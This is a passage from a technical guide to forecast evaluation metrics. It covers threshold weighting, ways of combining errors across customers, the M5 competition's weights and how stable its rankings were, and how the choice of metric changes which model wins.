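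The weight can rise gradually across the boundary. For daily rainfall in Sydney, Taggart used a weight that was zero below 35.8 mm, a level exceeded about 12 times a year, and rose steadily to one at 42.2 mm, exceeded about six times a year. Of two systems at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, one was better at forecasting the 90% quantile of heavy rain one day ahead and the other was better at forecasting the 25% quantile, so even within the range that matters most, the better system can depend on which quantile is the target.

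In *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations*, Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) describe Jive, the system the Bureau uses to evaluate its public forecasts. Jive includes threshold-weighted scores, which can affect decisions about automation. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) reports that meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did, as measured by a threshold-weighted MSE.

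### What the score means for decisions

The threshold in these formulas can be read as a price. Suppose a company can buy the right to a customer's next payment at a fixed price, and it buys whenever its forecast is higher than the price. The forecast is 16,000 and the customer pays 20,000. The company correctly buys at a price of 15,000 and correctly declines at 21,000. At 18,000 it declines and misses a profit of 2,000. This missed profit is the company's regret, which is how much less it makes than a buyer who knew the payment in advance.

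The company has regret only at prices between the forecast and the actual. In this example, regret is 4,000 at a price of 16,000 and falls steadily to zero at 20,000. The total regret over all prices is the area of a triangle, 4,000 × 4,000 / 2 = 8 million, which is half the squared error. MSE is therefore proportional to the company's average regret if all prices are equally likely. The upper part of the squared error includes only the regret at prices above the threshold.

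Absolute error has a similar interpretation when every wrong decision costs the same. If a company manually reviews payments it expects to exceed some limit, a forecast of 16,000 for a payment of 20,000 leads to the wrong decision for every limit between the two. The length of that range is the absolute error. The upper part counts only the limits above a, so it suits a company that knows it will review only large payments but has not chosen the exact limit.

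Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, prove that this holds in general: apart from some technical exceptions, every consistent metric for the mean or a quantile is a weighted sum of regrets over all possible decision thresholds. Metrics for the same target differ only in their weights. Choosing a degree is one way to set these weights. For the mean, squared error (degree 2) weights all thresholds equally, whereas gamma deviance (degree 0) gives a threshold of 1,000 a weight 400 times that of a threshold of 20,000.

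A company that is unsure about the weights can plot each model's average regret against the decision threshold. Ehm and colleagues, who proposed this plot, call it a Murphy diagram. The table gives a few points from the diagram for the ten transactions, with the mean as the target.

| Decision threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0 | 270 | 0 |
| 900 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
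| 17,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 18,700 | 130 | 0 | 130 |

Model B forecasts 600 for each of the nine small transactions, so at a threshold of 700 it misses a profit of 300 on each, an average of 270 over all ten. Model A has no regret at any threshold below 950 but does worst at 17,000. Because the curves cross, the ranking depends on which thresholds matter. If one model's curve were lowest everywhere, that model would rank first under every consistent metric for the mean.

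In Taggart's simulation, the curves for systems A and B cross at a threshold of about 8. System A is better for people whose decisions depend on lower values, and B is better for everyone else. Loveday and colleagues report that the Bureau has found Murphy diagrams particularly useful for extreme thresholds.

### Limits of threshold weighting

The upper part is the same for all forecasts below the threshold. With a threshold of 5,000, forecasts of zero, 1,000 and 2,900 for the customer with a mean payment of 2,900 all have an expected upper part of 22.5 million. A company that selected models on this score alone could choose one that forecasts zero for most of its customers.

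The remedy is to keep some weight on the rest of the range, for instance by adding the lower part to a multiple of the upper part. The sum is still consistent for the same target. For the ten transactions, with absolute errors and a multiple of k, the scores are:

- Model A: 45 + 400k
- Model B: 360 + 100k
- Model C: 180 + 150k

With k = 1, this is the ordinary MAE, and model C scores best. Model B scores best if k is above 3.6, meaning that a unit of error above 5,000 costs the company more than 3.6 times as much as a unit below. The company can therefore choose between the two by estimating its costs, without exaggerating any forecast.

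Large values are also rare, so there may be little evidence about them. Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 cases of the most extreme heat, some of them probably from the same heatwaves. Threshold weighting does not add evidence. When Lerch and colleagues simulated tests for telling a correct predictive distribution from a wrong one, weighted scores generally did no better than ordinary ones, even when the interest was in the tail. Ordinary cases also contain information about which distribution is right, and a weighted score discards some of it. Taggart's simulation gave a different result because its two systems had opposite strengths, which cancelled in the MSE. The reason to use threshold weighting is that errors on large values have worse consequences.

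A model with a better upper part doesn't always forecast the large values that occurred any better, because the upper part also rewards avoiding false alarms. For heat beyond the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage over the physics-based system two days ahead came from cases where no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but a company that mainly worries about missing large values should check how much of a model's advantage comes from cases where they occurred and how much from cases where they didn't. It should use this breakdown only to understand the result, because ranking models on the large outcomes alone would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

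The company should also set the threshold from its costs or from earlier data before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can pick whichever threshold makes its preferred model win. Scores at different thresholds are not comparable, because raising the threshold can only lower the upper part, even when the forecasts stay the same.

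## Combining errors across customers, products and periods

Most companies forecast many customers or products over many weeks and want one score for all of them. Whichever metric they start with, how they combine the errors determines how much the large accounts affect that score.

### Pooled and averaged scores

Suppose one customer has sales of 1,000 and an absolute error of 100, and another has sales of 10 and an error of 10. Their WAPEs are 10% and 100%. A company can combine them in two ways:

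- Pooled WAPE adds up the errors before dividing: (100 + 10) / (1,000 + 10) = 10.9%.
- Averaged WAPE divides first and then averages: (10% + 100%) / 2 = 55%.

Each unit of error adds 1/1,010 to the pooled score, whichever customer it comes from. In the average, a unit of error for the small customer adds 1/20, 100 times the 1/2,000 it adds for the large one. Halving the large customer's error would cut the pooled score from 10.9% to 5.9% but the average only from 55% to 52.5%. Halving the small customer's error would cut the pooled score only to 10.4% but the average to 30%.

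A third option is to weight each customer's WAPE by revenue. If every unit has the same price and the revenue comes from the test period, the result equals the pooled WAPE: (1,000 × 10% + 10 × 100%) / 1,010 = 10.9%. If the large customer pays 1 per unit and the small one pays 50, their revenues are 1,000 and 500, and the weighted average is 40%. Measuring errors and sales in money instead of units would also give a pooled WAPE of 40%.

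Averaging per-customer WAPEs also favours low forecasts, as MAPE does. It divides each customer's errors by that customer's own sales, so customers whose sales turn out low get more weight. The effect is small if each customer's total sales over the test period are easy to predict. Weighting by last year's revenue doesn't remove it, because the division still uses this year's sales.

The order of operations matters for other metrics too. The table compares two customers, one 100 times the size of the other, whose forecasts have the same percentage errors.

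| Combined score | Large customer's contribution relative to the small one's |
|---|---|
| Average of per-customer WAPEs | equal |
| Pooled WAPE or MAE | 100 times |
| Average of per-customer RMSEs | 100 times |
| Pooled MSE | 10,000 times |
| Revenue-weighted average of per-customer MAEs | 10,000 times |

Taking the square root for each customer before averaging reduces the degree from 2 to 1. Weighting by revenue raises the degree by one, so the resulting degree depends on the metric being weighted. SAS offers volume-weighted averages of MAPE, MAE and RMSE side by side. With these weights, the large customer counts 100 times as much as the small one in the MAPE average and 10,000 times as much in the MAE and RMSE averages.

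Companies face the same choice when they combine periods. Suppose a model's error is 50 on a day when a simple benchmark's error is 100, and 10 on a calm day when the benchmark's error is 1. The average of the daily ratios is (0.5 + 10) / 2 = 5.25, which makes the model look much worse than the benchmark, but the ratio of the summed errors is 60 / 101 = 0.59. Genov and colleagues sum the errors within each series before dividing, so that a calm day can't dominate. They then weight every series equally, so, as they note, their rankings don't show where the most energy is involved.

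### Scaled errors

A scaled error divides a model's error by the error of a simple benchmark on the same series. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* introduced the best-known version, mean absolute scaled error (MASE). The benchmark is the naive forecast, which repeats the previous value, and its error comes from the historical data:

MASE = (MAE in the test period) / (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| in the history)

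A MASE of 2 means the model's errors average twice the size of the naive forecast's past errors. For seasonal data, the naive forecast usually repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same month last year. Unlike MAPE, MASE can handle zeros and negative values. Its denominator is also known before the test period, so MASE still favours the median for each series.

Suppose the large customer's sales typically change by 80 from one month to the next and the small customer's by 5. The errors of 100 and 10 then give MASEs of 1.25 and 2, which average 1.63. In that average, a unit of error counts 16 times as much for the small customer as for the large one. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) chose MASE for *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, partly because it balances series of different magnitudes. A company that wants its large accounts to dominate has to weight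 each customer's MASE by size. Weighting by sales gives (1,000 × 1.25 + 10 × 2) / 1,010 = 1.26, close to the large customer's 1.25.

Even with weights, a scaled error is not an amount of money. Suppose two customers both buy 1,000 a month, but one's purchases usually change by 10 from month to month and the other's by 200. An error of 100 gives a MASE of 10 for the first customer and 0.5 for the second. The first customer's error counts 20 times as much, although both forecasts are off by the same amount of sales.

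Root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) is the squared counterpart:

RMSSE = √[(MSE in the test period) / (average of (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² in the history)]

### The M5 competition's revenue weights

The M5 forecasting competition of 2020 weighted each series' RMSSE by revenue. In it, 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of unit sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). The organisers wanted forecasts of average sales. They rejected absolute errors because many products sell nothing on most days, so forecasts close to zero would have scored well. Taking the square root for each series slightly weakens the incentive to forecast the average. If the test period were a single day, RMSSE would be a scaled absolute error, which favours the median.

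The teams submitted forecasts for each product in each store, 30,490 series in all. The organisers added these up into totals for products, departments, categories, stores and states, which made 42,840 series on 12 levels. The final score, weighted RMSSE, is

WRMSSE = Σ wᵢ × RMSSEᵢ

wᵢ = (1/12) × (dollar sales of series i) / (total dollar sales)

The dollar sales come from the last 28 days before the forecasts start, so the weights don't depend on the outcomes.

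A company with two customers can use the same method with two levels, customer and total, and 1/2 in place of 1/12. Suppose the RMSSE is 0.8 for the customer with sales of 1,000, 1.5 for the customer with sales of 10 and 0.6 for their total. The weights are 0.495, 0.005 and 0.5, so the score is 0.495 × 0.8 + 0.005 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70, of which the small customer contributes about 1%.

Every level of the M5 has the same total weight, but the number of series per level varies enormously:

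| Level | Number of series | Average weight of one series |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 8.3% |
| State | 3 | 2.8% |
| Store | 10 | 0.83% |
| Category | 3 | 2.8% |
| Department | 7 | 1.2% |
| State and category | 9 | 0.93% |
| State and department | 21 | 0.40% |
| Store and category | 30 | 0.28% |
| Store and department | 70 | 0.12% |
| Product | 3,049 | 0.0027% |
| Product and state | 9,147 | 0.0009% |
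| Product and store | 30,490 | 0.0003% |

The first nine levels contain only 154 series but have 75% of the weight. Makridakis and colleagues justify weighting the levels equally by noting that dollar sales add up to the same total at each level, and that the competition did not focus on a particular decision. A company forecasting for a particular decision, such as how much stock to send to each store, has a reason to give more weight to the level at which it makes that decision.

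### How stable were the M5 rankings?

A ranking of methods is of little use if a similar set of products would change it. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues tested this in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021). They randomly split the 30,490 product-store series into two halves, summed the series within each half to form the higher levels, ranked the submitted methods on both halves and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The table shows the average correlation over 76 splits for the methods that finished highest in the competition.

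| Metric | Top 5 methods | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAPE | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Symmetric MAPE | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| MAE | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Revenue-weighted MAE | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| RMSSE | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| MASE | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| WRMSSE | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

The competition's own metric was the least stable, and WAPE was the most stable overall. Hewamalage and colleagues computed this WAPE for each series, averaged the results within each level and then averaged the levels, rather than pooling errors across series. Pooled WAPE ranks methods in the same order as MAE, so the MAE row is the better guide to its stability. On the product-store level alone, MAE had a correlation of 0.98 for the top 50 methods, compared with 0.71 for the single series of total sales. Pooled WAPE can therefore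 give very stable rankings when it covers many separate products.

They suggest revenue-weighted MAE as a reasonable alternative to WRMSSE because it is more stable. They also say it can be read as an error in dollars, but it can't, because their formula multiplies each series' MAE in units by its share of dollar sales instead of its price. If one product sells ten times as many units as another at the same price, the same percentage error counts 100 times as much for that product under their formula, compared with ten times as much if the error were measured in dollars.

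A stable metric also isn't necessarily useful. As the study points out, ranking models alphabetically would be perfectly stable. At the product-store level, symmetric MAPE had a correlation of 1.00, yet multiplying every method's forecasts by zero would have given the best score.

The scaled metrics became almost perfectly stable when the researchers weighted all 42,840 series equally. But the three product levels make up 99.6% of those series, so accuracy for stores and states hardly affects the average. In a test with only the top and bottom levels, though, WRMSSE rankings of the top 50 methods stayed nearly as stable as possible when the top level had about 5% of the weight, which was still about 1,500 times the weight of an average product-store series.

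Rankings changed even more over time. The correlation between the first and last 14 days of the test period was −0.14 for WRMSSE and −0.07 for WAPE, and no metric exceeded 0.10. This comparison also mixes near-term forecasts with forecasts further ahead. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, avoided that problem by testing five models on five successive 28-day periods. At the product-store level, the models finished in the same order every time. For total sales, one model came first in the fourth period and last in the fifth, while a close variant did the opposite. They call the final M5 rankings "somewhat of a lottery" and recommend using several test periods.

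They attribute this to errors on different products being related. If 100 products have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the error of their total has a standard deviation of 100. If all the forecasts have the same error each day, the standard deviation of the total's error is 1,000. A model trained on individual products doesn't learn to avoid such shared errors, and a score for individual products doesn't reveal them. A company that uses both product forecasts and totals should therefore score both and report the two scores separately before combining them.

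### When one series ruins the average

*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared 13 forecasting models on data that included 47 Danish electricity series. One series, for hydropower in an area with essentially none, was zero except for a single reading of 0.000001. The benchmark's historical error was therefore about 0.000000001, so two neural networks that forecast a small positive amount had MASEs of 400 million and 60 million. This pushed their mean MASEs across all 47 series into the millions. The series would hardly have changed pooled WAPE, because the larger of the two errors was only about 0.4 in the original units.

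Moghadasi and Ghaderi now exclude any series with fewer than three distinct values in its history. This is sensible for an area without hydropower but risky for customer accounts, because it would also exclude a customer who bought nothing for two years and then orders 20,000. *This Time is Different* (2025), which tests models on monitoring data from computer systems, instead scores nearly constant series separately with ordinary MAE.

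Medians limit the influence of extreme scores without removing any series. *Likelihood-Based Ergodicity Transformations in Time Series Analysis* (2026) forecasts economic data and reports a mean MASE that is often above 1 because of a few badly forecast series, while the median is below 1 in nearly all groups. The mean therefore makes the typical series look harder to forecast than it is. But if a company has 100 customers and the five largest already have above-median errors, those errors could grow tenfold without changing the median.

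Ranks are similarly robust. The ranking of models on the Danish data was the same with and without the hydropower series. However, ranks and win rates ignore the size of the difference between models' errors. Genov and colleagues found that a LightGBM model beat the grid operators' forecasts of wind and solar power in only 44% of comparisons, yet the pooled errors were about equal. Shchur and colleagues point out that win rates can also change when another model joins the comparison.

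They therefore also report a geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios together and takes the nth root. Each ratio is a model's error divided by a baseline's, and they limit it to between 0.01 and 100. If 46 series have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 100, the geometric mean is 1.10 and the ordinary mean is 3.11. Without such limits, a single error of zero would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other series, so *This Time is Different* adds a tiny constant to every score.

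Medians, win rates and geometric means all give a small customer as much influence as a large one. Suppose a company has one customer with sales of 1,000 and four with sales of 10. A new model doubles the large customer's error from 100 to 200 and halves each small customer's error from 4 to 2.

| Summary | Old model | New model | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled WAPE | 11.2% | 20.0% | Old |
| Average of customer WAPEs | 34% | 20% | New |
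| Median of customer WAPEs | 40% | 20% | New |
| Customers forecast more accurately | 1 | 4 | New |
| Geometric mean of errors, relative to the old model | 1 | 0.66 | New |

The total error rises from 116 to 208, and only the pooled score shows it.

### A reporting procedure

Pooled scores have the opposite weakness, because they can hide poor forecasts for hundreds of small customers. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, a proposed system for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, recommend reporting both a pooled score and one for the typical series. They also advise fixing the metrics and the rules for combining them before the final test. A company that cares about large accounts can report four results:

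1. **Pooled score.** Compute WAPE in money over all customers and periods, or pool another metric that matches the company's costs. Also report how much of the total error comes from the largest customer, since one account can decide the result.
2. **Typical-customer score.** Report the median of the customers' MASEs or WAPEs, with the number of customers for whom the score is undefined.
3. **Signed bias.** Divide the sum of f − y by the sum of y, so that a positive result means the forecasts were too high overall. Report it by region or customer group as well, because opposite errors cancel in the total. On skewed data, a model that forecasts medians will usually have a negative bias.
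4. **Results by size group.** Sort the customers by revenue before the test period and divide them into groups, for example the largest accounts that together bring in half of the revenue, the next 30% and the rest. Report pooled WAPE and bias for each group.

Grouping customers by their sales in the test period would recreate the forecaster's dilemma and favour exaggerated forecasts. New customers have no past revenue, so they need either their own group or groups based on something known in advance, such as contract value.

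If one model has the better pooled score and another has the better typical-customer score, the results by size group show where each model does better. The company could then use one model for its large accounts and another for the rest, if the difference persists over several test periods.

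## When the metric changes which model wins

On the ten transactions, model B has the lowest squared error, model C the lowest Poisson deviance and model A the lowest gamma deviance, although all three metrics are consistent for the mean. Choosing a target therefore doesn't always determine which model is best.

### When metrics with the same target must agree

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that all metrics consistent for the mean rank two forecasters in the same order if three conditions hold:

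1. Their information is nested, which means that one forecaster knows everything the other knows, plus something useful.
2. Their models are free of estimation error, so the parameters have the values that an unlimited amount of data would give.
3. Their models are correctly specified, so with the right parameters each model gives the true mean, given what its forecaster knows.

In each situation they can recognise, the better-informed forecaster reports the mean of the possible outcomes. Any metric consistent for the mean has its lowest expected score at that number, so the other forecaster can at best tie. The better-informed forecaster therefore does at least as well on every such metric when scores are averaged over all situations.

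The same result holds for metrics that are consistent for the median or another quantile. If the outcomes are also symmetrically distributed, the mean and median coincide, so MSE and MAE must also rank the models the same way. These results apply to expected scores, so chance can still reverse a ranking in a small sample.

### How the conditions fail

The metric can determine which of two forecasters ranks higher when they have different information, even if each reports the correct mean given what they know. Suppose nine out of ten customers are small and pay either 500 or 1,500 with equal probability, and the tenth is large and pays either 18,000 or 22,000 with equal probability. A small-account specialist predicts every small payment exactly but knows only the average for the large customer, and so predicts 20,000. A large-account specialist predicts the large payment exactly but knows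 only the average for the small customers, and so predicts 1,000 for each. The large-account specialist has the lower MSE (225,000 against 400,000), but the small-account specialist has the lower gamma deviance (0.001 against 0.26).

A misspecified model cannot fit well everywhere, so the metric determines where it fits. In an example by Patton, the outcome is the square of a predictor x plus noise, but the forecaster fits a straight line. The predictor is normally distributed with mean and variance 1. Minimising squared error gives the line 2x. Another metric for the mean that puts more weight on high forecasts gives 4x − 3, and one that puts more weight on low forecasts gives x + 0.75. At x = 3, where the true mean is 9, the three lines forecast 6, 9 and 3.75. At x = 0, where the true mean is 0, they forecast 0, −3 and 0.75.

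Estimation error creates a trade-off between simple and flexible models. Patton simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous five, and compared two forecasting models. One had the correct form but had to estimate six parameters from the latest 100 observations. The other repeated the last value. Repeating the last value gave a lower MSE, but the estimated model did better on metrics with a degree above about 3.5.

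Real forecasts can easily break all three conditions. Patton compared one-year forecasts of US inflation between 1982 and 2016. A survey of professional forecasters beat a survey of consumers at degrees below about 3.5 and lost to it at higher degrees. The Federal Reserve's staff beat the professionals at degrees above about 1.5 but not below. None of these differences was statistically significant, so we cannot tell from these data which group was better on any of the metrics.

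### Imperfect forecasts can still win on every metric

Patton's conditions guarantee that the metrics rank forecasts the same way, but this can also happen when the conditions don't hold. In *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, Krüger and Ziegel (2019) define one forecast as dominating another if its expected score is at least as good on every metric consistent for the mean. They show that one forecast can dominate another even when neither forecaster knows everything the other knows.

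Their first result concerns forecasts that need no bias correction, meaning that among all cases with the same forecast, the average outcome equals that forecast. Tichy's grouping by forecast checks for this property. If both forecasts have it, one dominates the other exactly when its values are more spread out, in a strict sense called convex order. More spread is better here because an unbiased forecaster needs information about the outcomes to forecast anything other than the overall average. For example, if an outcome is the sum of four independent parts with the same distribution, a forecaster who knows two of them dominates one who knows only one of the other two. The two account specialists' forecasts can't be ordered this way, because one specialist varies the forecasts more for small customers and the other varies them more for large ones.

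Krüger and Ziegel's second result covers imperfect models. Suppose two models use the same information and each reports the correct mean plus its own random error. These errors are symmetric around zero and unrelated to the unpredictable part of the outcome. If one model's error is less likely than the other's to exceed any given size, that model dominates.

Two crude forecasts of US inflation illustrate this, one that repeats the latest value and one that averages the latest four. Both exaggerate, since when the forecast for the current quarter rises by one percentage point, actual inflation rises on average by only 0.47 points for the first method and 0.77 for the second. Yet the four-quarter average has a much lower MSE, 0.89 against 1.41. A statistical test also rejects the hypothesis that the latest value is the better forecast on every metric for the mean, but does not reject the same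 hypothesis for the four-quarter average.

This result assumes that each model's errors average out, so it does not apply to a model that is systematically too low for large values. A company can draw a Murphy diagram to see whether one model does better at every decision threshold in its own data. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (Yen and Yen, 2018) adds a formal test of whether a benchmark does at least as well as a competitor on all metrics for the same target. In the paper's comparison of US economic growth forecasts, the experts' average did at least as well as an individual expert's forecast.

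### How often rankings change in practice

In a large study, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas and colleagues (2022) found that forecasting methods ranked similarly under the most common metrics, especially under metrics of the same type, such as two percentage errors or two scaled errors. However, they focused on average ranks, and percentage, relative and scaled errors all remove the size of a series before averaging. The finding is useful for a company that wants one method for thousands of similar products, but it is weak evidence about scores in which a few large accounts hold most of the money.

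*QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared MAE and MSE directly, using traffic data from applications at Alipay, a Chinese payment platform. The researchers tested ten models on 1,290 series in 18 set-ups, producing 232,200 results. The set-ups differed in the length of the history, how far ahead the models forecast and whether they used related series. For each series and set-up, the researchers ranked the models from 1 to 10, then averaged the ranks.

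| Model | Type | Average rank by MAE | Average rank by MSE | Place by MAE | Place by MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer | Deep learning | 2.86 | 2.56 | 1 | 1 |
| Chronos-2 | Foundation model | 3.36 | 4.84 | 2 | 5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Foundation model | 4.21 | 5.00 | 3 | 6 |
| PatchTST | Deep learning | 4.35 | 3.33 | 4 | 2 |
| TiRex | Foundation model | 4.36 | 5.45 | 5 | 7 |
| iTransformer | Deep learning | 4.67 | 4.07 | 6 | 3 |
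| TSMixer | Deep learning | 5.51 | 4.56 | 7 | 4 |
| DLinear | Deep learning | 7.26 | 6.58 | 8 | 8 |
| Exponential smoothing | Baseline | 9.17 | 8.99 | 9 | 9 |
| Seasonal naive | Baseline | 9.25 | 9.63 | 10 | 10 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on the metric, but this holds only for the winner and the bottom three models. The 0.73 correlation between the MAE and MSE rankings comes entirely from those four. Among the six models in between, the correlation is −0.26. Two of the three foundation models beat every deep-learning model except CrossFormer by MAE, but four of the five deep-learning models beat all three foundation models by MSE.

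All five deep-learning models keep or improve their rank when the metric changes from MAE to MSE, and all three foundation models fall. This is probably partly because Xue and colleagues trained and tuned the deep-learning models on squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the mean, but used the foundation models as released.

The model with the lowest MAE for a given series and set-up also had the lowest MSE in only 54.4% of cases. A company that picks one model for everything would choose CrossFormer under either metric, but for a company that picks a model for each series, the choice would often depend on the metric. The two metrics also agreed less on series that were hard to predict. Xue and colleagues sorted the series into eight groups, and the correlation between the two metrics' model rankings averaged 0.87 in the four more predictable groups and 0.64 in the other four.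 One would expect this if the mean and median differ more when outcomes are more uncertain.

### A marketplace where totals and customers gave opposite answers

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested forecasts of transaction value at their employer, Field Nation, an American marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work. The company plans around the total value of work completed each month. No subscription income steadies that total, a few large accounts dominate it, and individual buyers spend irregularly.

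The data cover 5,779 buyers from January 2021 to July 2026, of whom 1,887 had enough history to forecast. Islam and Mohammed compared 25 methods, including six foundation models, by forecasting six months ahead from eight dates. The method in production takes the value from the same month a year earlier and adjusts it for recent momentum.

| What they scored | Metric | Place of the production method |
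|---|---|---|
| Market total | WAPE | 2nd of 19 |
| Market total | RMSSE | 1st of 19 |
| Individual buyers | RMSSE | 23rd of 25 |
| Individual buyers, weighted by volume | RMSSE | 20th of 25 |
| Individual buyers, same 19 methods as for the total | RMSSE | 17th of 19 |

No method was significantly better than the production method on the market total, but 19 of the 24 other methods were significantly better for individual buyers. Six methods are missing from the comparison of totals, five of them because they learn from many series at once and there is only one total series. The last row of the table shows that their absence does not explain the reversal.

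The weight of the large accounts doesn't explain why the production method ranks higher on the total than on individual buyers either. A score for the total counts buyers by the money they spend, but weighting the individual scores by volume raised the method only three places. The likely explanation is that errors on individual buyers cancel in the total. In a typical month, the total moves by 7% of its average level, compared with 32% for the median buyer. Almost any method can forecast a smooth total, so the differences between methods show up in the irregular series of individual buyers.

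Islam and Mohammed then sorted all the buyers by size, divided them into groups and scored the 19 methods on each group's total.

| Number of groups | Buyers per group | Place by median WAPE | Place by mean RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 14 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 14 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 17 |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Most of the fall happened with the first split, even though each of the five groups still had more than a thousand buyers. When the researchers assigned buyers to groups at random, which spread the large accounts around, the production method fell more slowly, to 6th, 10th, 15th and 16th by WAPE. In the first row, which covers a slightly longer set of dates, the production method came second on one metric and fifth on the other, so the effect of the metric on the total was not always small.

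The metric also mattered when models performed more similarly. LightGBM had a lower average RMSSE across buyers than the production method, 0.91 against 1.09. But its absolute error was significantly higher when the researchers pooled all buyers and months, so a company could justify choosing either model depending on which score it reported.

The same pattern appears outside Field Nation. On the M5's Walmart data, a similar method came first of seven for total sales and last for individual products in individual stores. On Australian tourism data, where the individual series are already smooth, it also fell from first to last, but only one of the six other methods was significantly better than it for individual series.

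For each buyer, Field Nation averages the forecasts of the three methods with the lowest past RMSSE. This lowered the average RMSSE from 0.946 with the production method to 0.724. Perfect hindsight would have lowered it to 0.540, so the averaging achieved about 55% of the possible reduction. Using a single neural network, DeepAR, for nearly every buyer would have achieved 52%. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing the production method, and choosing separately for each buyer added little.

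### When a few large values decide the result

In the ten-transaction example, the large transaction supplies 99.9% of model A's MSE and 90% of its MAE, so the comparison depends mostly on that one case. The same thing happens in large datasets. According to *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Chatfield found in 1988 that five of the 1,001 series in an early forecasting competition dominated its RMSE rankings. In the hardest group of series in QUITOBENCH, TimesFM-2.5 had an MAE of 0.63 and an MSE of 565. The square root of 565 is about 24, nearly 40 times the MAE, which is possible only if a few errors were enormous.

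The standard way to check whether one model is really better than another is the Diebold–Mariano test. For each period, subtract the second model's error score from the first model's:

d = S(f₁, y) − S(f₂, y)

Then divide the average difference by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance:

DM = (average of d) / √(V/n)

Here, n is the number of periods and V is the variance of the differences. For forecasts several periods ahead, V also includes twice the covariances between nearby periods, because overlapping forecasts tend to be affected by the same surprises. In a large sample, a result above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

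If we treat the ten transactions as independent periods, the average difference in squared error between models A and B is 1,358,250, with a standard error of 1,515,750. The test statistic is therefore 0.90, far from significant, even though model A's MSE is more than six times B's. A larger transaction would not make the difference significant, because the statistic is always 1 when a single case supplies the entire difference. When several equally large cases all favour the same model, the statistic is roughly the square root of their number, so a company needs about four of them to reach significance. The test is unreliable with so few influential cases, which is a reason to use other checks too.

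Pooling many customers makes almost any difference statistically significant. Islam and Mohammed found no method significantly better than the one in production when they tested 126 errors for the market total, but found 19 when they tested 66,068 errors for individual buyers. The buyers' errors are not independent, because a slow month affects thousands of buyers at once. To account for this, the researchers averaged the differences across buyers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods remained significantly better. Moghadasi and Ghaderi avoid the name Diebold–Mariano for comparisons across many series, because the original test compares errors over time within one series.

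### Resampling customers and leaving out the largest

Resampling shows how much a ranking depends on particular customers. The company draws customers at random from its test data, with replacement, until the sample has as many customers as the original data. It keeps each customer's periods together, because errors for the same customer tend to be related, and recalculates every model's score. It repeats this a few thousand times and counts how often each model wins.

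If each of the ten transactions comes from a different customer, the exact probabilities are easy to work out:

| Metric | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| MAE or WAPE | 35% | 7% | 58% |

Model A wins whenever the large customer is missing from the sample, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With more customers, the chance of missing any particular one rises to about 37%. A model whose lead depends on one customer will therefore lose in more than a third of the samples.

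Islam and Mohammed resampled the buyers 2,000 times. The production method finished 23rd in 1,992 of the samples and never moved by more than one place. They take this as evidence that a few large accounts did not cause the result. But the ranking they resampled gives every buyer equal weight, so no single account could have influenced it much. Resampling the volume-weighted ranking would have been a harder test. A company that cares about large accounts should resample the score it will actually use, such as pooled WAPE in money.

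A simpler check is to leave out the largest customer, then the five largest, and recalculate the scores each time. Without the large transaction, model A wins on both metrics, with an MAE of 50 compared with 200 for C and 400 for B. The case for B or C therefore depends on one transaction, though this does not mean that A is the best model.

The company should use past revenue to choose which customers to leave out. Leaving out the largest actual payments would favour low forecasts, just as scoring only the largest payments favours high ones. The company should also keep the score for all customers as the main result, because the large customers are the ones it wants to forecast well. If leaving out one customer changes which model wins, the best remedy is to test the models over more periods. Resampling cannot replace this, because it only reuses customers already in the data and cannot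 show how well a model would forecast a payment larger than any of theirs.

### One metric or several?

Kolassa objects to scoring one set of point forecasts with several metrics, because a single number cannot be the best forecast for all of them. For a skewed quantity such as the lognormal payment, even a perfect forecaster will therefore look poor on at least two of MAPE, MAE and MSE. Patton goes further and recommends that forecasters know the exact metric in advance, even if they already know the target, so that they can fit their imperfect models to that metric. Averaging results over several metrics could hide the model that is best on the one that matters.

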